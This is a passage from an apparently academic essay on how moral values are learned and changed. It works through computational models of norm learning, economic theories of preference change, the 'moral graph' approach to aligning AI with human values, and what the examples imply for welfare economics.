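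They then simulated many generations of a society that began with narrow values. In each generation, some agents formed an attachment to someone other than their caregiver. When they formed these attachments at random, the results depended heavily on how many did so:

- With 5 per cent, values hardly changed.
- With 15 per cent, the society became impartial after many generations.
- With 25 per cent, impartial principles dominated after three generations.

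When agents mostly became attached to those they met often, who tended to belong to their own group, even 25 per cent took about ten generations to change which values prevailed. Without internal alignment, values barely changed in any version. Once a society was impartial, attachments within a group did not narrow its values again, because impartial principles already covered the people in that group. But hatred of one individual could narrow a learner's values.

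These simulations show that attachments could widen moral concern, not that they have done so. As Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues acknowledge, real people can also respond to the conflict by treating one person as an exception, caring less about that person, or living with the inconsistency. It is hard to infer from behaviour which of these has happened, since someone who helps one outsider may have become impartial or may just be fond of a friend. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) applies a related model to human judgements about self-driving cars. This tests whether the model can infer people's moral weights, but does not test the pressures on a learner's own weights.

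Unlike the new flatmate, a learner in this model changes her values. External alignment gives her the values of the people she loves, whatever those are. Internal alignment can take her beyond anything her society approves of, but it judges values by whether they are consistent with her feelings. If she feels for someone because she has seen how they suffer, her feelings may well be a guide to what is right. But the equation treats love and hatred alike, so it cannot distinguish a considered change of values from drift. Edelman and colleagues make the same criticism of preference models.

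### Learning from consequences

People also learn from how their choices turn out. The psychologist Fiery Cushman proposed in 2013 that moral judgement draws on two ways of doing this, one that attaches value to actions and one that attaches it to outcomes. Computer scientists call the first kind of learning model-free:

Q(a) ← Q(a) + η(r − Q(a))

Q(a) is the value of action a, r is the latest result, and η is the learning rate. Suppose a child hits a playmate and gets a scolding worth −10. If η is 0.5 and the value of hitting starts at 0, it falls to −5 after the first scolding, −7.5 after the second and −8.75 after the third. The child now has an aversion to the act of hitting itself.

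Model-based learning works out an action's value from its likely outcomes:

Q(a) = Σ_o P(o | a)V(o)

P(o | a) is the probability of outcome o after action a, and V(o) is how good that outcome is. A slap in a school play still has a model-free value of −8.75, but its model-based value is 0 because nobody gets hurt.

Cushman used this split to explain a familiar pattern in moral dilemmas. Many people would divert a runaway trolley so that it killed one person instead of five, but would not push someone in front of it to save five. The numbers are the same, but on this account, people have learned to dislike pushing others and have not learned to dislike using railway switches. A moral rule such as "never push anyone" can therefore come from the results of many past actions.

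In *Learning From Outcomes Shapes Reliance on Moral Rules versus Cost-Benefit Reasoning*, Maier, Cheung and Lieder tested whether results also change how people approach moral dilemmas in general. Across four experiments, 2,328 participants made 13 decisions in realistic dilemmas where a moral rule favoured one option and cost-benefit reasoning favoured the other. Participants saw the outcome of each decision before the next dilemma. For some, cost-benefit decisions turned out well and rule-based ones badly, while others saw the reverse.

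Participants moved towards whichever strategy had produced better consequences. Since each dilemma was different, they could not have just learned to repeat an action. Computational models of their choices indicated that many participants had learned about the strategies in general. In the model-free equation, *a* would then stand for "follow the rule" or "weigh the costs and benefits". If so, people who disagree about rules and consequences may differ in experience rather than temperament.

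The shift could still come from either of Cushman's methods. Experimenters can distinguish them with a task in which each choice usually leads to one situation but occasionally to another. Suppose obeying an order usually leads to situation X, disobeying usually leads to Y, and someone who obeys unexpectedly ends up in Y, where things go well. A model-free learner then becomes more likely to obey, while a model-based learner becomes more likely to disobey, because disobeying usually leads to Y.

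Learners like these can discover what works without needing anyone's approval. But V(o), the standard for a good outcome, stays fixed, so they learn about means but not ends. They may learn which actions are right if they already care about the right things, but if they care only about money, they will learn how to make it.

Outcomes also cannot test every reason for following a rule. One broken promise may turn out well even though a habit of breaking promises would destroy trust, and participants would not see that harm in 13 separate dilemmas. A person who thinks a promise binds them whatever happens has no reason to reconsider after a bad result. Participants who moved away from rules may therefore have accepted, perhaps without noticing, that they should judge choices by their consequences.

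Railton (2017) sets a more demanding standard for distinctively moral learning. He applies the model-based account to morality and looks for evidence that people acquire evaluations that don't depend on their own point of view. Someone who had learned such an evaluation would count a stranger's injury as bad even if it didn't affect them. This learning would change V(o) itself, which the experiments on strategies were not designed to do.

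*Moral decision-making 'on the fly'* (2025) reports two experiments in which participants learned new moral rules from a teacher's corrections instead of from the consequences of their decisions. Their preferences shifted towards the new rules when those rules led to utilitarian choices, meaning choices that did the most good overall. Corrective feedback is a form of approval, but this result suggests that people don't absorb every approved rule equally. Their existing values seem to affect which rules they adopt.

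### Inferring a group's rules from what its members do

A newcomer to a group often gets no explanation of its rules and sees few violations. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) built artificial agents that learn rules mainly by watching others comply. Each agent assumes that the others share a set of rules while pursuing their own interests. When another agent passes up something it would want, the observer takes this as evidence of a rule.

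The update for each possible rule ν is

P_{t+1}(ν) ∝ P(a | ν)P_t(ν)

where a is what the other agents just did. The agents use the Boltzmann formula to work out how likely that behaviour would be if the rule were in force. Suppose someone walks past an apple on a neighbour's land. If the chance of this is 80 per cent with a rule against taking such apples and 20 per cent without one, each observation multiplies the odds of the rule by 4. A learner who began at 5 per cent would be at 46 per cent after two observations and 98 per cent after five.

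The learner then acts on a modified reward:

R′ = R − Σ_ν P(ν)C(ν)v(ν)

Here v(ν) is 1 if the agent breaks rule ν and 0 otherwise, and C(ν) is how much the agent minds breaking it. The programmers set C(ν), so the agents learn the rules but not why they should care about them.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan placed the agents in a simulated world where they ate apples, which grew back more slowly as a nearby river became polluted. One learner joined three experienced agents who followed five rules, such as an obligation for cleaners to clean the river once it was more than 30 per cent polluted. The learner considered 68 possible rules and learned most of the five real ones within 300 steps, whereas methods based on trial and error need millions. The group earned more total reward, and fewer of its apple fields dried up, when the experienced agents followed the five rules than when they followed none.

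The learner had more trouble inferring that farmers were obliged to pay a cleaner in apples. Farmers had to chase the cleaner to pay, and often failed. After 300 steps the learner gave this rule an average probability of only 0.4, because it treated farmers' difficulty in complying as evidence that there was no rule.

It also inferred many rules that did not exist. By the end it had found 83 per cent of the five real rules, but only 32 per cent of the rules it had inferred were real. For example, it wrongly concluded that nobody may move when the river is more than 55 per cent polluted. No one had ever moved under those conditions, but only because the cleaners never let the river get that dirty. Some of the other false rules were near-duplicates of real ones, because the agents updated each rule separately.

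In another experiment, six agents had limited lifespans, and novices replaced those that died. A prohibition on taking too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps. Obligations tied to a role tended to disappear even with lifespans of 600 steps, since a novice had only one other agent in the same role to learn from. Agents also sometimes dropped an obligation halfway through, which made the obligation harder for others to detect.

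Groups of three agents that started with no rules eventually agreed on some. An agent unsure whether a rule existed would sometimes follow it as an experiment. Others took this as evidence for the rule and complied, which strengthened the first agent's belief. Many of the resulting rules served no purpose.

These agents observe what others do and assume that a shared rule explains it. They don't learn what is right or, strictly speaking, even what others approve of. In Bicchieri's terms, they treat a descriptive belief as if it were a normative one. The rule about moving near a polluted river shows how this can go wrong. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan left out punishment and praise, which they note would give agents both evidence of a rule and a motive to follow it.

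### How a pointless rule can help

In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022), Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had agents learn mainly from punishment. They trained populations of 12 agents, 8 at a time, to gather berries. Each agent was a neural network that started with no concept of a norm and adjusted its behaviour to increase its own long-run reward.

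Each berry was worth 4 points. One colour was poisonous, and 100 steps after an agent ate it, every later berry was worth only 1 point. The delay made it hard to tell which berry had caused the drop. Agents could also fire a beam that took 20 points from the user and 35 from the target. In some conditions, eating a taboo berry made an agent appear a different colour to the others, and anyone who then hit that agent received 35 points, a net gain of 15.

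| Condition | Taboo berries | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | none | agents never learned to avoid the poison |
| Important rule | the poisonous one | agents learned to avoid it |
| Added pointless rule | the poisonous one and a harmless one | agents learned to avoid the poison faster and more fully |

The pointless rule led agents to spend time and points punishing each other over a harmless berry. Even so, groups with both rules earned more in total during the middle of training. The difference was significant in three of the ten periods that Köster and colleagues compared, and in two after they corrected for multiple comparisons.

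They explain this by the order in which agents learn. Agents have no reason to avoid a taboo berry until others punish reliably, and punishing takes practice. A second taboo gives them more violations to practise on. The skill of chasing and hitting a violator carries over from one rule to another, but each agent has to learn separately which berries to avoid. Among groups with only the important rule, those that punished more early on spent much less time poisoned later (a correlation of −0.79 across 15 populations). With both rules, the correlation was −0.39, too weak to be conclusive in a sample of that size.

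The benefit also depends on the setting. In an earlier version of the paper, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), Köster and colleagues varied the number of agents, the number of berry types and the delay before the poison took effect. The pointless rule tended to help more in crowded worlds and on harder problems, but not consistently. The finding is evidence that a pointless rule can help, but weaker evidence that human societies have such rules for this reason.

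*Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (2018) explains trivial rules as a way for members of a group to check whether others will enforce the rules that matter, rather than as practice. Serious violations may be too rare to show this, but trivial rules come up often. In the paper's simulations, groups with many trivial rules that took little effort kept more of their members after those members wrongly came to doubt that enough people were willing to punish violations.

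Köster and colleagues' agents learn only what others punish. The experimenters decided which berries were taboo, and an agent that had not learned the poison's effects could not tell the useful taboo from the pointless one. If the experimenters had made the most nourishing berry taboo, the same process would have taught agents to avoid it too.

In *Tabula rasa agents display emergent in-group behavior* (2025), agents that started with no concept of a group developed in-group behaviour. They gathered coloured resources and earned more by interacting with others who had collected the same ones. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* (2026) found that people change how they punish violations after watching others punish them. Learners can therefore acquire norms about enforcement as well as about the original behaviour.

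Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, objects that trial and error does not guarantee what a system has learned. An agent that avoids taboo berries might be responding to their colour, where they grow or the other agents nearby. Alcaraz therefore pairs a learning agent with a supervisor that reasons about explicit norms and their exceptions. This makes it easier to see which norm the agent is supposed to follow, but somebody still has to supply the norms or extract them from examples.

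In *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs*, Sileno and Zurek (2026) suggest that newcomers to a group usually encounter its norms first, and may later come to understand them through the values those norms are meant to promote. They add that adapting to a norm doesn't imply endorsing it. Köster and colleagues' agents can't come to understand a norm through the values behind it. If the poisonous plant died out and another plant produced berries of the same colour, the agents would keep avoiding those berries as long as others punished eating them.

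## When a change of values counts as learning

An update rule describes how a person's values change. Calling that change learning implies that the new values are better than the old ones, and the rule alone doesn't show that they are.

Suppose Julia has eaten meat all her life, then visits a poultry farm and starts ordering lentil curry instead of chicken. Julia says the visit taught her something, but her brother says she has become sentimental. They agree about everything she has chosen, so her choices cannot settle whether she learned something.

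### If tastes never change

One reply is that Julia's tastes haven't changed. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) argue that tastes "neither change capriciously nor differ importantly between people". On their view, we don't argue over tastes because, like the Rocky Mountains, they are the same for everyone and will still be there next year. When behaviour changes, they think economists should look for a change in incomes or prices, including implicit prices.

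Their theory treats a household as a producer. People buy goods in order to make the things they ultimately want, which Stigler and Becker call commodities:

U = U(Z₁, …, Z_m), where Z_i = f_i(X_i, t_i, S, Y)

Here Z_i is a commodity, such as an enjoyable meal, X_i stands for the goods that go into it, t_i is time, S is skill and knowledge, and Y covers everything else. The function U never changes. A commodity's shadow price is what it costs the household to produce one more unit, and this price falls as people become more skilled. In Stigler and Becker's example, people who hear more good music become better at appreciating it, so they get more out of each hour and listen more.

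Julia might have learned to cook lentils in the same way.

| Dish | Cost in money and time | Units of enjoyment | Cost per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Lentils, first attempts | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Lentils, after months of practice | 6 | 4 | 1.5 |

She switches to lentils because she can now produce enjoyment that way with fewer resources. Or perhaps she always wanted meals that caused no suffering, and the farm visit taught her that chicken causes more of it than she thought. Stigler and Becker explain advertising similarly, as changing people's beliefs about what a product will do for them but not their tastes.

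The theory explains some patterns that people usually attribute to character. Older people may be slower to give up meat, even if they care about animals as much as younger people do, because they have fewer years left to benefit from a new way of cooking. A brief rise in the price of chicken may have little effect on what people eat, because new habits take effort to acquire.

Parts of this account are testable. If Julia switched because of her cooking, she should still choose chicken at a friend's house, where her skill makes no difference. If she lacked information, a vet who has worked on such farms for years should not change after one more visit. But if Julia refuses the chicken and the vet gives up meat too, a defender can always propose that they gained some other knowledge, such as a more vivid sense of what the birds go through. Nobody observes the commodities directly, so no set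 of choices could show that a taste had changed. Stigler and Becker accept that their thesis "does not permit of direct proof" and ask economists to judge it by how much it explains.

Even if Stigler and Becker's theory is right, it doesn't settle the argument against Julia's brother. In their theory, knowledge can be "real or fancied", and a misleading advertisement can change behaviour as much as an accurate one. We would still have to ask whether Julia's beliefs about the farm are true. The theory also doesn't allow for tastes getting worse. A heroin user gets less euphoria from each dose as use continues, and may take more to compensate. Stigler and Becker treat this as a rise in the price of euphoria, and conclude that a user who foresaw it accurately is better off than if someone had prevented the use.

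### New reasons, same ranking

Dietrich and List also keep something fixed, namely the person's ranking of bundles of properties. In *Reason-Based Rationalization* (2013), they let a context include the state of the person, such as being sober or drunk. The person's preferences among the options then change because M, the set of properties that motivate the person, changes.

Suppose chicken is tasty but involves animal suffering, while lentils are free of suffering but not tasty. Julia's fundamental ranking of bundles of properties is {no suffering} > {tasty} > {}, where {} is the empty bundle. Before the visit, only "tasty" motivates her, so she compares {tasty} with {} and takes the chicken. Afterwards, both properties motivate her, so she compares {tasty} with {no suffering} and takes the lentils.

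A change in Julia's values predicts more than a change in cooking skill does. Julia should refuse the chicken at her friend's house, and she should refuse a tasty dish she has never seen before if lentils are available and she learns that an animal suffered for the dish. As with Carla's calorie counts, some property of the context must also differ between the two periods, such as whether Julia has visited the farm.

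But the same mathematics also describes people who stop considering a reason. Dietrich and List's William forgets about politeness when he smells chocolate, which is also a change in M. If Julia moved in with friends who never mentioned animals, and she gradually stopped thinking about animals herself, the model would represent her earlier change in reverse, without indicating that anything had gone wrong.

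### Choosing an outlook

Julia may have some control over how she sees meat. Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues (2021), in *A Theory of Chosen Preferences*, model people who adopt worldviews that shape how they judge their experiences. Suppose there are two worldviews and two dishes, with these utilities:

| Worldview | Chicken | Lentils |
|---|---|---|
| Meat-eater's | 6 | 2 |
| Vegetarian's | 1 | 9 |

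Julia's outlook can mix the two. Let α be the weight on the meat-eater's worldview now, α′ the weight she chooses for the next period, and z(α′) the dish she will then prefer. U(α, z) is the average utility of dish z, using those weights. She chooses α′ to maximise

(1 − λ)U(α′, z(α′)) + λU(α, z(α′))

In the first term, she judges her future meals by the outlook she will have then, and in the second, by the one she has now. The number λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on her present outlook, so a low λ means she has a flexible mind.

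If Julia begins as a committed meat-eater, staying one is worth 6 and becoming a vegetarian is worth 9(1 − λ) + 2λ, or 9 − 7λ, so she converts if λ is below about 0.43. If λ is 0.6, she doesn't convert, but she might if she already had doubts. At that level of flexibility, people whose weight on the meat-eater's worldview is below about 0.83 become full vegetarians, and those above it become full meat-eaters. Bernheim and colleagues prove that with two worldviews of this kind, people don't stay in between. Two people who differ only slightly in their doubts can therefore end up with opposite values.

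They also consider people who don't foresee that their outlook will change again. These people never cycle back to an earlier choice, because each change of dish brings a worldview under which they rate their new choice more highly than they rated the previous one. Every conversion therefore seems to them an improvement, whether or not the new outlook is correct. This follows from the assumption that people choose outlooks partly for the satisfaction they bring. If the meat-eater's worldview gave chicken a utility of 12, a sufficiently flexible vegetarian would take up meat and feel just as sure of having made progress.

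### Giving past and future selves a say

Bernheim and colleagues describe what people do, whereas Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, asks what people should do when they expect their values to change. Someone deciding whether to have a child may not want one now, but may expect to be glad of it as a parent. Pettigrew proposes treating such a person as a collective of past, present and future selves.

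The person should use present beliefs about what will happen, together with a weighted average of all the selves' utilities. For an action a, this gives

V(a) = Σ_s p(s) Σ_k w_k u_k(a, s)

where p(s) is how likely the person now thinks state s is, u_k is the utility function of self k, and the weights w_k add up to 1. Suppose Julia, still a meat-eater, is certain that giving up meat would give her the vegetarian's utilities above. The weights are 0.2 for her past self, 0.5 for her present self and 0.3 for her future self.

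| Julia's past | Keep eating meat | Give it up |
|---|---|---|
| She has always eaten meat | 6.0 | 0.2 × 2 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 9 = 4.1 |
| She was a vegetarian as a child | 0.2 × 1 + 0.5 × 6 + 0.3 × 6 = 5.0 | 0.2 × 9 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 9 = 5.5 |

In the second case, the decision depends on her childhood values. If she has always eaten meat, she should give it up only if her future self's weight is above 4/7, or about 0.57. The threshold is the same as in the previous model because 1 − λ in that model corresponds to the future self's weight in this one.

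The result can depend on how finely we describe what might happen, so Pettigrew proposes describing states in enough detail to include everything that any of the selves cares about. Julia's calculation has to include how the chicken lived, even though only her later self cares about that.

An average like this is a reasonable way to be fair to one's different selves, but it doesn't identify which of them is right. Suppose a sect promises Julia such fervour that her future self would rate lentils at 20. With the original weights, joining would be worth 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 20 = 7.4, more than the 6 she gets from staying as she is. We could give her future self less weight, but only if we had already decided that conversion would impair her judgement.

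### What would make a change an improvement

We can try to judge a change from one value to another without a complete theory of what is good. Edelman and colleagues collect several criteria for doing so from philosophers.

By Charles Taylor's criterion, a change of values counts as learning if the new value corrects an error or omission in the old one. Julia may have thought that the hens lived in a yard, which was an error of fact, and Stigler and Becker's appeal to information is enough to explain her change. Or she may have known all along how the hens lived but never treated it as a reason. This omission is, in Dietrich and List's terms, a property missing from M. William's forgetfulness fails Taylor's test because it creates an omission instead of correcting one.

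Ruth Chang's criterion applies when two values conflict. A third, more comprehensive value may explain when each should take priority. Edelman and colleagues give the example of honesty and tact, which respect for the other person might reconcile. Julia might be torn between kindness to animals and gratitude to her grandmother, who has made chicken soup. If she comes to value care for everyone her choices affect, she might have a reason to stop buying meat but still eat the soup, since refusing it would hurt her grandmother without helping any chickens.

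David Velleman suggests that values emerge as considerations that remain good from many standpoints. Honesty is useful to different people, in different situations and at different times, whereas a craving for chicken matters to one person for an hour. This criterion depends on which standpoints we include. Cheap meat looks good to the shopper, the farmer and the restaurant owner, and the verdict may change only if we also include the hen's standpoint. Julia and her brother disagree about whether to include it.

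Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, combine the first two criteria in a definition of wisdom. A person considers value A wiser than value B in a given context if, having learned to choose by A, they no longer need B there, perhaps because A clarifies what mattered about B or balances B with other important values. They distinguish a gain in wisdom from a shift of focus. A parent who moves from instilling discipline to igniting curiosity may feel that a sense of achievement was the aim all along, and that curiosity serves it better. If the parent then turns to creating a healthy family environment, that is a shift of focus, because the parent now cares about a different good.

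### Values as policies of attention

To compare values in this way, we need a definition precise enough to tell one value from another. Klingefjord and colleagues start with attentional policies, which are the criteria a person pays attention to when choosing. For example, someone looking for a restaurant in which to catch up with an old friend may check whether it is open and whether it is quiet enough for an intimate conversation. Only the second policy is constitutive, because the person sees attending to intimacy as part of living well and not just as a means to an end. Klingefjord and colleagues define a value as a set of constitutive attentional policies that people often use together in the same kind of choice.

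This definition makes vague words like "honesty" more precise. One person who values honesty may attend to the limits of the evidence for a claim, another to how a listener might misunderstand it, and a third to whether their words match their feelings. Under this definition, these are three different values.

It also partly answers Schwarz's worry that people can notice things that don't move them. Julia may notice the colour of the plates, but she doesn't think that attending to it is part of living well. But this answer relies on her own account of what matters to her, and people can be wrong about that. She might sincerely say that she attends to the animals when she is actually moved by her new friends' approval.

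### The moral graph

Klingefjord and colleagues then used these definitions to combine many people's values, in order to produce a target for training AI systems. They recruited 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three questions that a user might ask ChatGPT: a Christian girl asking whether to have an abortion, a parent asking how to make a son do his homework, or someone asking what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 used.

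The process had four stages:

1. A chatbot built on GPT-4 asked participants what ChatGPT should consider in its answer, and what they themselves had attended to in similar choices. It summarised each person's value on a card, and participants could ask for changes.
2. The system merged cards that described the same value.
3. GPT-4 wrote stories about people who moved from one value to another in a particular context. Each participant read three and said whether the person had become wiser.
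4. If a majority agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second, labelled with the context.

The result was a moral graph with 85 values and 100 arrows. The judgements of wisdom formed only one small cycle, and the researchers ignored its arrows when they ranked the values.

They ranked them with PageRank, an algorithm devised to rank web pages by the links between them. In its usual form, the score of value v is

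r(v) = 0.15 + 0.85 Σ_u r(u)/n(u)

The sum covers every value u with an arrow to v, and n(u) is the number of arrows leaving u. A value therefore scores well if it improves on values that score well. Suppose participants judge that "spark curiosity" improves on three other values, and that "help the child find a purpose" improves on "spark curiosity". The three values at the bottom each score 0.15. Curiosity scores 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.45, or about 0.53, and purpose scores 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.53, or about 0.60. Purpose ranks first although only one arrow points to it, whereas ranking by the number of incoming arrows would put curiosity first.

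This assumes that wisdom is transitive, so that if B improves on A and C improves on B, C also improves on A. That is plausible when each step clarifies the same concern, but less so if the context changes between steps or one step is really a shift of focus.

Ninety-seven per cent of participants produced a card, and 89 per cent felt that the process represented them well. The researchers also showed participants their own value between two neighbouring values, one that others had judged wiser and one they had judged less wise, and 89 per cent agreed that its position was fair. These results are encouraging for questions as divisive as abortion, but people can accept the result of a fair procedure without thinking that the winning value is wiser than their own.

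Klingefjord and colleagues also looked for signs that the graph brings out expertise. In the 60 conversations where a participant mentioned having had or considered an abortion, the most common value was "informed autonomy". It rose in the PageRank ranking as more judgements came in, but slipped slightly in a ranking by direct votes. They had hoped for this result, but it concerns one value, which came up in only 22 per cent of those conversations, or about 13.

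The interviews may also have changed the values they were meant to record. One participant began by writing that abortion was murder, and ended with a card about helping users to follow their religious beliefs. She objected that she could not encourage anyone to follow a false religion. The chatbot replied that the card concerned only her own values, and she accepted it for fellow Christians. The researchers count such conversations as successes because they move from slogans to underlying values. But this participant's claim that her faith was true for everyone seems to have been part of what she valued, and the card omits it.

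The stories raise a similar difficulty, because GPT-4 wrote them to make each transition look like a plausible gain in wisdom. A participant who said yes might have been responding to a well-told story, a risk that Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge. Giving other participants an equally persuasive story about the opposite change would test this. If majorities approved of both changes, the arrows would reflect how the stories were told.

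An arrow also records what most participants think, and they may be wrong. A story about Julia's change of heart might win a majority in a city full of vegetarian restaurants and lose in a town that depends on poultry farming. The first people to object to a widespread practice would usually fail to win the majority needed for an arrow. Klingefjord and colleagues concede that the graph is limited to wisdom people have already reached.

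This was early work, done only in the United States and with models from 2023 and 2024. At the end of 2025, Edelman and colleagues were still using the same trial as their case study. They listed as open questions whether the method can work for larger and more diverse populations, and how to tell help with moral reflection from subtle manipulation. Kanwal and Tran (2026) address the second question in *Constructive Alignment*. They argue that a change in someone's values should be one the person endorses on reflection, that it should have a sound basis in evidence, and that there should be limits on manipulation.

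### Indoctrination

Suppose Julia gave up meat because she joined the sect. Its leaders control what she reads and tell her that people who eat meat are corrupt. A year later she says that she used to be blind and can now see.

Her own approval is poor evidence, because the sect produced it. Pettigrew discusses a similar problem with nudges, which are small changes in how someone presents a choice. One test of a nudge is whether the person approves of it afterwards. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein objected that some nudges lead to experiences that change people's values. Pettigrew explains that these people may approve of the nudge only because their values changed.

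Asking about second-order preferences (preferences about which preferences to have) is not enough either. *Mistakes or Reflexive Preferences* suggests using them to find out whether people identify with a change in themselves. That would help with a smoker who wishes not to want cigarettes, but Julia now identifies completely with her new values. She would probably have rejected them if we had asked her before she joined, but people also reject in advance some changes that turn out to be improvements.

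The criteria of improvement do only a little better if Julia applies them on her own. She can name an omission in her old values, because she used to ignore animals. The sect's doctrine is also comprehensive, since it covers when to be honest (with members) and when to be loyal (if outsiders ask questions). Velleman's criterion counts against the doctrine, but only if we include the standpoints of outsiders and former members, and the sect has taught Julia to dismiss those.

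To judge whether she learned something, we can ask whether the same methods could have convinced her of the opposite. Isolation and praise would work as well for a sect that ate only meat, so her conversion by those methods is no evidence that eating meat is wrong. The farm visit is different, because it probably would not have changed her mind if the hens had been thriving. We can also ask whether her new values survive once she hears from critics and can leave without losing her friends.

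This test applies to how Julia came to hold a value, and a value can be right even if someone acquired it badly. If the sect happens to be right about hens, Julia has better values than before but has not learned them, much as someone can guess the right answer in an exam.

### Adapting to deprivation

Now suppose there was no farm and no sect, but Julia lost her job and could no longer afford meat. After a year she says she doesn't miss it and has learned to appreciate simple food.

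Bernheim and colleagues' model explains why people might adapt this way. When lentils are the only option, Julia's present outlook gives them a utility of 2 whatever worldview she adopts next, so the term with λ doesn't affect her decision. She therefore adopts the worldview that rates lentils most highly, even if her mind is not very flexible. With λ at 0.6, becoming a vegetarian is worth 0.4 × 9 + 0.6 × 2 = 4.8, and remaining a frustrated meat-eater is worth 2. She would have kept her old worldview if she could still have bought chicken.

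In this model, giving her back her income would not expose the adaptation. As a vegetarian she values her present life at 9 and going back to meat at only 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 1 = 3, so she would carry on eating lentils. If someone still doesn't want a thing once they can have it, that doesn't prove they have realised it is less good than it seemed.

Part of what she says may still be true. She has eaten lentils for a year and has probably discovered how good they can be, which is learning in Stigler and Becker's sense. That experience supports her claim that lentils are better than she thought. She has discovered nothing new about meat, so she would have no evidence for a claim that meat was never worth wanting.

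A useful test is whether her reason would also be a reason for someone who could still afford both. The suffering of hens passes, since it is a reason for rich and poor alike. "I can't have it anyway" applies only to people who can't have it, and it is a reason to give up the wish, not evidence that the wish was mistaken. Giving it up may still be sensible, since constant longing would add to her troubles.

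The test matters more when other people have imposed the deprivation. Kanwal and Tran cite feminist and critical race scholars who refuse to take preferences at face value under structural inequality, because unequal power shapes what people want from work, how much risk they accept and how readily they obey. A woman who has never been allowed to take a job may say she has come to see that a woman's place is at home. If her reasons would also persuade women who are free to work, she may have thought the matter through. But if they amount to the trouble she would face for wanting anything else, her contentment is no evidence that she is better off without the choice.

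The test can also be too strict. Poverty might teach Julia that she used to buy expensive food mainly to impress people, and her richer friends might dismiss this because they have never had to find out. The best judges would be people who have lived both ways, but their values have changed too.

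## Consequences for welfare economics

When economists assess a policy, they usually take what people would choose as a guide to what is good for them. If commuters would choose a bus route over the money it costs, economists conclude that the route makes them better off, and they measure the benefit by the most the commuters would pay for it. Inferring benefit from choice relies on several assumptions, and each fails in at least one earlier example.

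| Assumption | Example of failure |
|---|---|
| People choose for their own benefit | Dora owns up to a mistake because she values honesty |
| They understand their options | Saudi men misjudge how many neighbours would disapprove of their wives working |
| A menu matters only through what they take from it | a donor gives when asked but would rather not have been asked |
| Their values stay the same | Julia loses her income and stops wanting meat |

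### Knowingly choosing what is worse

Sen's 1977 essay *Rational Fools* concerns the first assumption. Sen distinguishes sympathy, where other people's welfare affects a person's own, from commitment, where a person chooses an action despite expecting it to leave them worse off than an alternative would.

Suppose Farah and Gil each give $50 to help free a stranger who was unjustly imprisoned. Farah has slept badly since she read about the case, and giving lets her sleep. Gil sleeps well either way and would benefit more from a $50 dinner, but he thinks nobody should be in prison without a fair trial. Farah acts from sympathy and Gil from commitment. Only Farah is better off for giving, so the choice to give doesn't by itself show that the giver benefited.

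Gil may get some satisfaction from doing the right thing, but that satisfaction may be worth less than the dinner. Farah might be tempted to take a pill that made her forget the prisoner, since it would end her distress. Gil has no distress, and so would not have that reason to take it. An economist could still define Gil's welfare as whatever Gil chooses, but "people choose what is better for them" would then be true by definition, and we could not learn from it how well Gil's life is going.

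### Better as "never passed over"

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, argue that choices can guide a planner simply because they are the person's choices, whatever the motives behind them. They count x as better for a person than y, written x P\* y, if the person never chooses y from a menu that contains x. For someone who satisfies the weak axiom, this is the same as ordinary revealed preference.

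P\* can also rank some options for some people who violate the axiom. Ben's choice between tea and coffee depends on whether the café also has juice, so P\* does not rank those two. But he never orders juice when he can have tea or coffee, so both are better for him than juice.

P\* has no cycles, provided the person chooses something from every finite menu. Suppose P\* ranked tea above coffee, coffee above juice, and juice above tea. Offered all three, the person could not choose any of them, because each is never chosen when a drink ranked above it is available. P\* also ranks as many pairs as any criterion can without implying that some choice is a mistake. If another criterion ranked x above y and P\* did not, the person would sometimes choose y when x was available, and the other criterion would imply that this choice was a mistake.

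The last-apple guest takes nothing when there is one apple, and apple 1 when there are two. The guest therefore sometimes chooses each of these options when the other is available, so P\* ranks neither above the other. If these are the only two apples, P\* does rank taking nothing above taking apple 2, because the guest never takes apple 2 when taking nothing is possible. The guest leaves apple 2 when it is the last one, and prefers apple 1 when both are there. This ranking seems wrong, because the guest may like apple 2 almost as much as apple 1.

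A planner could avoid it by treating "the last apple" as a separate option. Bernheim and Rangel accept that different analysts may describe options differently, but suggest that a feature belongs to the option if it would remain when somebody else made the choice. A red car is still red if a planner picks it. They call features that depend on who chooses, or when, "ancillary conditions". These can affect choice, but the planner leaves them out of the evaluation.

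The rudeness of taking the last apple depends on who chooses, because it disappears if the host puts the apple on the guest's plate. Sen made a similar point in 1997 about a guest at a garden party who would be glad to be shown to the most comfortable chair but would not rush to take it. A sensible host would hand over the apple. To get that advice from P\*, the host would have to know the guest's motives well enough to ignore the choice from the small basket as a product of manners.

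Bernheim and Rangel prove that if each setting produces its own consistent ranking, and any menu can occur in any setting, then x is better than y under P\* exactly when x ranks higher in every setting. Calorie counts reverse Carla's ranking of the canteen's dishes, so P\* ranks no pair of them. Bernheim and Rangel also show that standard welfare analysis is approximately right when inconsistencies are small, but this result doesn't apply to Carla, whose ranking reverses completely.

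### Discarding mistaken choices

A planner can rank more options by discarding some of a person's choices. Bernheim and Rangel would discard those in which the person misperceived the menu because of a failure of attention, memory, forecasting or learning. In their example, someone chooses x when they hear the options described, and y when part of the description is in writing. If we learn that the room was dark, we should rely on the choice of x, because the person may not have been able to read the written part.

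This kind of evidence must come from something besides choices, perhaps an eye test, a quiz about the options or a brain scan. In their work on addiction, Bernheim and Rangel cite neuroscience to argue that drug-related cues disrupt the brain's forecasts of reward. They therefore discard choices made when such cues are present and rely on others, such as commitments people make in advance.

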